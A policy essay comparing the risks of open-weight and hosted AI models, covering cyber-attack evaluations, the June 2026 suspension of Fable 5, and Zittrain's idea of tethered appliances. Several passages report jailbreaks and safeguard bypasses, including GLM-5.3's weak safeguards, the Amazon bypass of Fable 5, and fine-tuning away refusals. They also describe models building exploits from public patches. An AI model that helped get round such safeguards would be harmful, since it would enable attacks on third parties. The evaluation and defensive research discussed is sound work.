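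On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results as easily.

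These results look much worse for open-weight models than AISI's earlier ones, but the two studies measured different things. The earlier study measured a lag in time, by finding an older closed model with a similar score, while the later one measured the gap in ability between Kimi K3 and the best closed models at the time. A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability when those models are improving quickly.

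AISI had estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. It measured length by the time a human expert would need. If the doubling time is *D* months and an open-weight model is *L* months behind, the leading closed model can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

*2^(L/D)*

With a lag of four to seven months, that comes to between 1.8 and 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, so the same lag meant a bigger gap. Kimi K3 first completed The Last Ones only about three months after Mythos Preview had, but it was far less reliable.

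The Decoder suggests another reason for Kimi K3's low scores. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Fable, one of Anthropic's hosted models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so there would have been few answers about advanced hacking to copy. If this speculation is right, safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of hacking skills to open-weight models.

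### Tests since the summer

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

The security research firm Irregular also saw rapid progress. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one, though it solved nothing in a harder test on real software. By October, Irregular had tested GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

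These gains did not clearly shorten the lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, using an index of several cyber tests from the research organisation Epoch AI. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in 2026. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of bug-finding, but SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) noted that it did worse than Western models on other security tests.

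Closed models have meanwhile improved again. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI tested only OpenAI's models, so the results don't show how far open-weight models lag behind.

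### What a release adds on the day

If another company now released a model that hacks about as well as GLM-5.3, it would add little risk, because criminals turned away by hosted services can already download GLM-5.3. The exception would be a model that is much cheaper or small enough to run on ordinary computers. GLM-5.3's own release added more risk, because until then criminals had mainly had access to weaker open-weight models or to hosted models with safeguards.

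In September, Anthropic staff argued that the marginal risk is large. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with safeguards on. They also compared GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview.

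Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison deserves some caution. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 is roughly level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. It may therefore have the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview without being nearly as good. The finding about weak safeguards is easier to believe, since AISI and CAISI had found weak safeguards in other Chinese open-weight models.

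Hosted models can also be misused. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using AI models, mostly closed ones, to plan attacks. An equally capable open release adds less risk when hosted models are easier to misuse.

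Marginal risk can also mislead when companies release models one after another. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last freely available one. Kimi K3 moved the average on The Last Ones from step 11 to step 17, and the next release could use step 17 as its baseline. After five or six such releases, the public may have a capability that nobody would have released all at once. A developer or regulator can guard against this by also comparing each model with what was freely available a year or two earlier.

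### Time to prepare

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some time. When a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, defenders with access to it can look for the flaws it would exploit and fix them before an open-weight model catches up. Anthropic tried to use this time with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic says these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

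Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Suppose a hosted model becomes able to find a type of flaw in January, and an open-weight model can do so by July. A company that makes remote-access software gets early access to the hosted model in February, finds a flaw in March and publishes a fix in April. The refrigerator firm uses the software but does not install the fix until September. The six-month lag protects customers who install the fix before July, but the firm is open to attack for two months.

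Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with Mozilla's Firefox browser, whose repaired code becomes public before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked backward from the repairs and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, it could produce a web page that let an attacker read the files and steal the passwords of anyone who opened it. Defenders who use AI to repair flaws faster therefore also have to deliver the repairs to users faster.

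At first, defenders seemed to be using their time well. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software, which criminals combined with either cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to hosted ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It added that the weaknesses were all familiar and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

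This is much better evidence than Kapoor and colleagues had in 2024, but it concerns a different threat. They asked whether open-weight models helped criminals find unknown flaws, whereas the centre described criminals exploiting known weaknesses faster, more cheaply and more persistently. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from open-weight models, because some attackers were using hosted ones. The refrigerator firm is slow to install updates, so even familiar attacks become more dangerous to it when criminals can afford to try them on everyone.

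### How openness can reduce risk

Released weights also help people make AI safer. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that some research on security and on how models work internally is impossible without weights. Companies often retire hosted models, which makes experiments hard to repeat, and their filters can block legitimate studies of harmful behaviour. AISI's own Model Transparency team does some research that requires weights. Outsiders can also find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose.

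Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. A bank or hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own machines to search its private code for flaws.

The model host Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, said this was overstated because a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

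A senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre also thought AI favoured attackers for now, arguing that defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This undermines the sixth step of the 2024 analysis, because defenders may have access to the best tools and still be slower to use them.

The benefits of an open release should also be compared with what is possible without one. Project Glasswing showed that a company can help defenders without publishing weights, so the additional benefit of a release goes mainly to defenders whom such programmes leave out. There could be many of them, because a company choosing partners is likely to think of large software makers before a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program.

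Finally, Kapoor and colleagues argued that hosted models concentrate power, because the developer alone decides what a model will and will not do for everyone who relies on it. If many services depend on one model, they may also fail together, as when the Meltdown and Spectre flaws affected processors worldwide. Open-weight models let more people decide how a model behaves and may lead to more varied systems. But Kapoor and colleagues conceded that a few companies would still dominate the supply of chips. Derivatives of one popular model may also share its weaknesses.

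The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses more on control after release. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, the report finds that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limits, and that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. It therefore calls for stronger critical infrastructure and for institutions that can respond to new threats. These measures would help against misuse of both hosted and open-weight models.

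### Biology

The evidence on hacking is incomplete, and there is far less on biological weapons. AISI's July study covered only cyber capabilities, and AISI warned against applying its results to anything else. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker would still have to do difficult laboratory work.

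Newer evidence suggests a larger effect. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

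That figure measures how well people wrote instructions, not whether they could follow them, and AISI checked only selected instructions in a laboratory. It also describes leading models in general, not open-weight models in particular. The report covered models released up to October 2025. Open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months on average, so the best of them have probably now passed the models in the report in general ability, but that does not show that they are equally good at virology.

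The developer of an open-weight model can test for the worst case directly. For its August 2025 paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models. This was useful evidence about one release, but much stronger open-weight models have appeared since.

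A better test would give one group of novices an open-weight model without its safety training, a second group a hosted model with its safeguards on, and a third only the internet. All three would attempt the same harmless laboratory procedure, chosen because it needs similar skills to a dangerous one. The difference between the first two groups' results would directly estimate how much help an open release adds.

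## Are hosted models the revocable appliances Zittrain warned about?

A developer that hosts its model can repair or withdraw it when something goes wrong, which counts in favour of hosting when people compare risks. Zittrain worried that vendors were gaining the same power to change or disable products people already owned, and he expected governments to use it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone.

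### The recorders in people's living rooms

In 2004 TiVo, the maker of the closed video recorder, sued the satellite television company EchoStar for building similar recorders into its receivers. A Texas jury found that EchoStar had infringed TiVo's patent. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable recording and playback in all but 192,708 of the millions of infringing units that customers already had (Zittrain 2008, *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*).

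Courts could already order the destruction of infringing goods, but in practice officials raided warehouses rather than collecting fake Rolexes from people's homes. EchoStar's boxes regularly contacted the company for new software, so it could obey the order by sending an update that removed the feature.

Zittrain called products like these tethered appliances. They are appliances because they are easy to use and hard to modify, and tethered because the vendor can change them remotely. Unlike a toaster, a tethered appliance can gain or lose functions overnight after it is sold, so Zittrain thought its owner was really renting it, even after paying the full price.

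A tether makes an order to disable devices practical, but the vendor still has to carry it out, and EchoStar was slow to do so. The order was on hold when Zittrain wrote, and the company changed its software and kept offering recording, according to WilmerHale's *Patent Contempt*. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that EchoStar could no longer dispute the instruction to disable the recorders, because it had not challenged that instruction in its first appeal. The court also upheld a $90 million sanction, according to Perkins Coie's *Federal Circuit Alters Test for Contempt in Patent Cases*.

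### Perfect enforcement

Zittrain used "perfect enforcement" to mean enforcing a law thoroughly through the technology itself, without relying on police or courts to catch each offender. He described three methods, and a company that hosts a model can use all of them.

Preemption means designing a product so that people cannot use it in forbidden ways. On Microsoft's Zune music player, a song received from another owner stopped working after three plays or three days. Anthropic similarly uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies, to stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking.

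A specific injunction changes a product that people already use, as the Texas court tried to do with EchoStar's recorders. For a hosted model, the equivalent is an order to withdraw it or stop serving certain users.

The third method is surveillance. TiVo's recorders reported what people watched, so the company knew that viewers had replayed Janet Jackson's "wardrobe malfunction" three times as often as any other moment in the 2004 Super Bowl broadcast. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5's customers for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

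Anthropic introduced its classifiers and data retention as its own safety measures. Zittrain's concern was that once a company has such tools, a government can control what many people do by pressuring that one company.

Zittrain thought enforcing laws through vendors was dangerous even when the laws were good. Automated rules make mistakes, as when a US-sponsored service for helping Iranians evade censorship blocked every web address containing "ass", including usembassy.state.gov. Repressive governments can use the same tools. Skype's partner in China, for example, agreed to censor words such as "Falun Gong" in text messages. Enforcement through a vendor also needs the cooperation of far fewer people than older methods, which relied on police officers, landlords, banks and others who might refuse or tell the press.

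Zittrain made two concessions that matter for AI. He accepted that complete elimination would be ideal for some material, including images of child abuse and designs for nuclear weapons. He also saw that regulators could be more relaxed about releasing things that can be recalled, or, as he put it, "if cats can easily be put back into bags." By the same reasoning, a developer can more easily justify launching a hosted model with imperfect safeguards than publishing its weights.

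Hosted models differ from EchoStar's recorders because outsiders can build on them through an API. They are closer to Google Maps, which Zittrain discussed in the same chapter. He called the map service generative but "contingent", because Google could revoke a developer's key at any time and for any reason. Anyone able to regulate Google therefore had power over everything people built on its maps. A hosted model with an API is contingent in the same way and, unlike the original iPhone, is tethered without being sterile.

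### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department told the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Legally, the department was requiring a licence for such access. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

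Willison published the log of a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 6:57 p.m. in California, the model replied, "Hi! How can I help you today?" A minute later, about four and a half hours after the letter arrived, the program got an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8.

If the Upper Sorbian teacher's friend had built his program on Fable 5, her pupils in Germany would have lost their conversation partner that night. He could have switched to Opus 4.8 by changing a line of code, but he would have had to check whether it handled Upper Sorbian as well. A copy of an open-weight model on the school's own machine would have kept working.

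Zittrain expected tethers to allow precise orders that apply to some users and not others. The Commerce Department singled out a group, but Anthropic could not identify its members, so Americans lost access too.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether there was an emergency. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks considered the bypass serious and said Anthropic had refused the administration's earlier request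 to fix it or withdraw the model.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models for testing.

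Customers therefore got back a different product, and none of them could choose to stay on the 9 June version. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before.

The episode was milder than Zittrain feared in one respect, because Anthropic still had the weights of both models and could restore the models as quickly as it had withdrawn them. Zittrain worried most about permanent deletion, and asked readers to imagine that the censors of *Ulysses* had been able to destroy every copy.

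However, the arrangement that produced the order remained in place. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the rules for new models as still "ad hoc". Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first.

On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run across borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this release, Rio de Janeiro's release a day later, and a Japanese model marketed as free from the risk of export controls as responses to the American order. The marketing may well have been a response, but the models cannot have been, because Z.ai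 could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day and Rio had announced its family of models in April.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on export law, so the order's validity depends partly on whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad asks Fable 5 a question. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for some transaction. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that nobody had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

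*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals. To cover those living in the United States, the department needed the concept of a "deemed export". The law treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country.

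It is hard to say whether answering a prompt counts as releasing the model. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Users of Fable 5 send and receive text, and never see its weights, architecture or code.

The government could reply that access to a model reveals some of what its weights contain. A rival can ask the model many questions and train another model on the answers, a method known as distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay responds that the rules on deemed exports exclude ordinary finished programs, even though a skilled person can work backward from one to something like its source code.

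Another theory concerns the model's answers rather than the model itself. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, points out that a user in a restricted country might get a hosted model to write code for a missile guidance system without needing the weights. Rozenshtein thinks the law arguably covers such answers, but adds that this would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. The letter also restricted the models by name and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

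In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access. Export law fits model weights better because the weights are the technology itself, although published weights raise separate questions.

No court resolved the legal doubts about the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued on 23 June to overturn it, but the company dropped the case once access returned. Users still lost access on the night of 12 June, because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours despite disagreeing with it. EchoStar, by contrast, had kept its customers' recorders working for years.

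### Who wants the tether?

Zittrain expected PCs to become closed because customers feared viruses. In a July 2008 post on Future of the Internet's *Generativity* page, he described the book's prediction that tethered appliances would overtake the PC, rather than exist beside it, as one of its "more contestable" claims. Adam Thierer, on the Technology Liberation Front blog, accused him of offering a false choice, because people could have both tethered and open devices.

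People who use open-weight models have less reason to fear them than PC owners had to fear their machines. When a PC caught a virus, its owner was usually among the victims, even if the machine also sent spam to strangers. But a student who uses an open-weight image model to make a sexual picture of a classmate gets the intended result, and the classmate is the one harmed. A criminal who uses GLM-5.3 to break into the refrigerator firm likewise has no complaint about the model. The victims are not the developer's customers, so they cannot respond by switching to a competitor.

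If most of the harm falls on third parties, pressure to close open-weight models should come mainly from governments and developers, not from customers. This is an inference from Zittrain's theory and the harms that researchers have recorded. He has not made this argument about open weights, but he has made a similar one about software in general. In a spring 2026 interview, Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, he said that software developers do not bear the full cost of securing their software, and that governments normally step in to correct this kind of market failure. He added that a model like Mythos could prompt a less hands-off approach if it left everyone exposed.

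The events of June are consistent with the inference, although they concerned hosted models. Researchers at one large company reported a problem with another company's model, and a government acted on the report. No customers had asked for Fable 5's withdrawal, and many had complained to Anthropic that the model's safeguards were already too broad.

Buyers' reactions to the shutdown also support this view. According to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Legion said each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. Its lawyer warned in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, a commentary from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and risk managers, treated the bypass as less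 interesting than the government's ability to switch off a leading model with one directive. Amazon's customers had also told the company they wanted the control that open weights gave them.

Legion and Amazon are not typical buyers, since Legion was in the middle of a lawsuit and Amazon was promoting its own model. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite Palantir, an American defence contractor that urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate", but Palantir sells services to companies that take this advice. A survey asking ordinary businesses whether they worry more about misuse of AI or about losing access to it would be far better evidence.

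Purchases are better evidence than statements, but the evidence from purchases is mixed. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. They were writing less than three weeks after the shutdown, so fear of losing access to American models can explain little of that rise. Low prices and better models probably explain more. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly software developers, who can easily change models.

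Most people who use AI still choose hosted models. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, few of whom could have run a model of that size themselves. They accept the tether because the product is good and convenient, much as people moved their e-mail from their own PCs to websites.

Post objected that locked TiVos do not make open PCs less generative. Zittrain answered that people might move so much of their work to online services that they would stop caring whether their computers could run anything except a browser. This argument does not depend on people fearing viruses, and it describes the popularity of hosted models better than his argument about security does.

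The inference about third parties has limits, because some harms fall on whoever downloads a model. For example, the refrigerator firm might put a fine-tuned model with weakened safety training on its website, and the model might insult a customer. An AI agent with access to its owner's files and bank account could do its owner much more harm. If such accidents became common, buyers might ask for locked-down models, as Zittrain expected PC owners to ask for locked-down computers.

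For now, government control may even discourage closure. The Commerce Department could have Fable 5 switched off because one company held the only copies, but it had no comparable way to switch off GLM-5.2 on other people's machines. Such an order gives customers who fear interruption a reason to move to a model the government cannot control.

### Open models as munitions or as a check on power

In November 2023 an interviewer for The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* asked Zittrain whether AI companies had stopped publishing their models for good safety reasons or out of self-interest. He replied that he did not know and was "bemused by people who think the answer is obvious". He saw two problems. On what he called a "munitions view", giving everybody access to a technology capable of great harm might be bad. But it could also be very bad if a few actors controlled such a technology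 while everyone else was subject to it and could not see or understand it.

Zittrain described himself as "kind of all in on generativity", with exceptions such as technology that would help somebody build a nuclear reactor in the backyard. He did not say whether AI was an exception, but he compared it to asbestos, which is extremely useful, gets into all sorts of things, and is very hard to remove if people come to regret it. His example was an airline's chat service, so he was talking about AI in general. The comparison seems to fit open-weight models better than hosted ones, because a company can replace a hosted model everywhere at once.

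Lawrence Lessig, who founded Creative Commons to help people share their work freely, has taken a firmer position. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, written when Llama 3 was Meta's current model, he compared open weights to "a bomb that you're making available for free", with no sure way to defuse it. He rejected the argument that openness had made software safer and would do the same for AI, pointing out that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country nuclear bombs.

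Lessig was mostly concerned about the future, and thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk. He also accepted that people in developing countries might get AI only through open projects. He would worry less if there were reliable ways to stop people from removing safeguards, better ways to control AI systems, and kill switches built into chips. A kill switch would be a tether in the hardware, and whoever controlled it would have the power that Zittrain feared. The comparison with bombs also leaves out the main reason for publishing weights, which is that people do many useful things with them. Zittrain's chemistry set, which is both educational and dangerous, is a better comparison.

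Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued the opposite in the *Wall Street Journal* on 29 July 2026 and at greater length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August. He thinks AI becomes dangerous mainly when a few people or institutions control it, so the best protection is to distribute it widely. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win bad cases, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do now. He similarly expects widely available AI to make computer systems more secure, because defenders could use it to repair them.

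The example of the lawyers works because each side in court can answer the other. Many harms from open-weight models lack this symmetry. A student cannot use her own image model to undo a deepfake a classmate made of her. In hacking, defenders do benefit from the same models, but the refrigerator firm still installs its updates months late. Zuckerberg partly allows for this. He says defenders must always have more resources than attackers, he wants governments to get early versions of new models, and he would change his approach to biology if examples of harm began to appear.

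His essay also treats wide access and wide control as nearly the same. Meta plans to offer free AI agents to billions of people, with a private mode that even the company cannot see into. If those agents run on Meta's machines, everyone will have access, but Meta can still change or withdraw the agents. Users also gain control only if the weights are released, and Zuckerberg promised to release "some" models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was publishing the weights of one, Muse Glimmer, and would open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

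In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), the technology writer Mike Masnick agreed with Zuckerberg about open weights, the dangers of centralisation and opposing restrictions on foreign open models. But he called Zuckerberg the wrong messenger, because he held him more responsible than anyone for replacing an open web with a closed social network. He also recalled that Facebook had sued a company that tried to build on top of it, and suspected that Zuckerberg had discovered the dangers of concentrated power because Meta was losing the AI race. In *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, Battelle (2026) was also sceptical of the July article, and thought the technology companies were really fighting over who would own the customer.

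Zuckerberg's motives do not make his argument wrong, and they matter little to someone who has already downloaded Muse Glimmer, since Meta cannot take the copy back. They matter more to people counting on Meta's next release. Meta had stopped publishing the weights of its leading models before it changed its mind in August, and it could stop again if openness no longer suited its business.

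## What can a developer still decide before release?

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it can retrain the model, test it for another month, offer it only through an API or never release it. Meta still has these options for its next model, but it cannot undo the release of Muse Glimmer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

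Tse and colleagues conclude that the work of reducing risk has to shift to training and to the sites that distribute models. A developer chooses its training data long before anyone sets a release date, and before it knows how capable the model will be. Casper and colleagues note that it may discover only at the end of a long training run that it filtered the data badly. Correcting the mistake can mean retraining the model from scratch.

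### Testing the model an attacker would have

Soon after a developer releases a model's weights, somebody can publish a version that refuses nothing. Counting how many dangerous requests a new model refuses is a common way to estimate misuse, but it is therefore a poor guide to how an open-weight model could be misused. For its 2025 study of gpt-oss, OpenAI built the dangerous versions itself, kept them private and tested them.

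OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in hacking or in biology and chemistry. The second is whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

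OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train gpt-oss further but could not have built it from scratch. It first made a version that refused almost nothing and was otherwise about as capable as the original. It then used a web browser to train one version to be as good as possible at biology, and 264 challenges from security competitions to train another to be as good as possible at hacking.

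The biology results show why developers need to test more than refusals. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above 20%, OpenAI's rough baseline for human experts, but was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI compared this version with o3, which it had already judged to be below the High level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average, and gpt-oss scored roughly three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1.

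Training gpt-oss for hacking raised its scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention by making them against a live system.

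OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, and the company released it. The study has limits, several of which OpenAI listed itself. OpenAI used small training sets, gave the model only simple tools, and did not try putting back the hazardous material it had filtered out of the original training data. It also did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the comparison, so they may have been more dangerous than they looked. If so, gpt-oss added less risk than it appeared to, but the total risk from open-weight models was larger than it appeared.

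GLM-5.3 gives another reason for caution. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training a developer does after the main run. On one test of building attacks, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks, up from 39 for GLM-5.2.

Z.ai had more money and expertise than most attackers, but OpenAI's method is supposed to account for capable attackers. To measure the worst case for GLM-5.2 in June, a tester would have had to bring out abilities that the model's own developer brought out only in August. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its developer changes the post-training. That would cover GLM-5.3's release, but not an outsider who improved GLM-5.2 in the same way. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between models with and without safeguards grows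 with model size, which makes results from small models a poor guide to large ones.

### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can also try to limit the dangerous knowledge an attacker could extract from a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on the full dataset and others on a version from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

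Their filter started with a list of technical terms and flagged any document containing at least two of them. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, more than 8% of the collection. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents for the last phase of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers avoided working with dangerous information by testing the models on harmless facts that someone planning a biological attack would also need to know. They discarded many of the multiple-choice questions because a model could score 46% on the original test just by choosing the longest answer. On a harder version, which did not show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common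 sense.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (rounds of adjusting the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. That was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge, which matters for users like the refrigerator firm, who don't want to undo the filtering.

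O'Brien and colleagues did not think 10,000 steps was much of an obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They thought finding good training material might be a bigger obstacle. The harmless dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would probably be harder to assemble. Their models were also small and deliberately undertrained, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

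Filtering training data limits what a model learns during training, but the model can still use information supplied in a prompt. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself, but its user could search for them too, so the model might add little.

Filtering also does not work well against tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn these from almost any data because they don't require precise knowledge. Stability AI's filtering of pornography likewise did not stop people from making sexual derivatives.

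How well filtering works may also depend on how thoroughly a developer does it. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, then compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that cut. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology. Half of a large dataset may still be enough for a model to learn from. Casper and colleagues add that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes it hard to work out why one filter succeeds and another fails.

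Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because a model needs to understand insecure software to write secure software. Casper and colleagues list filtering such closely connected skills as an open problem. Z.ai would have had trouble filtering out GLM-5.3's hacking ability without damaging the coding ability it was advertising.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

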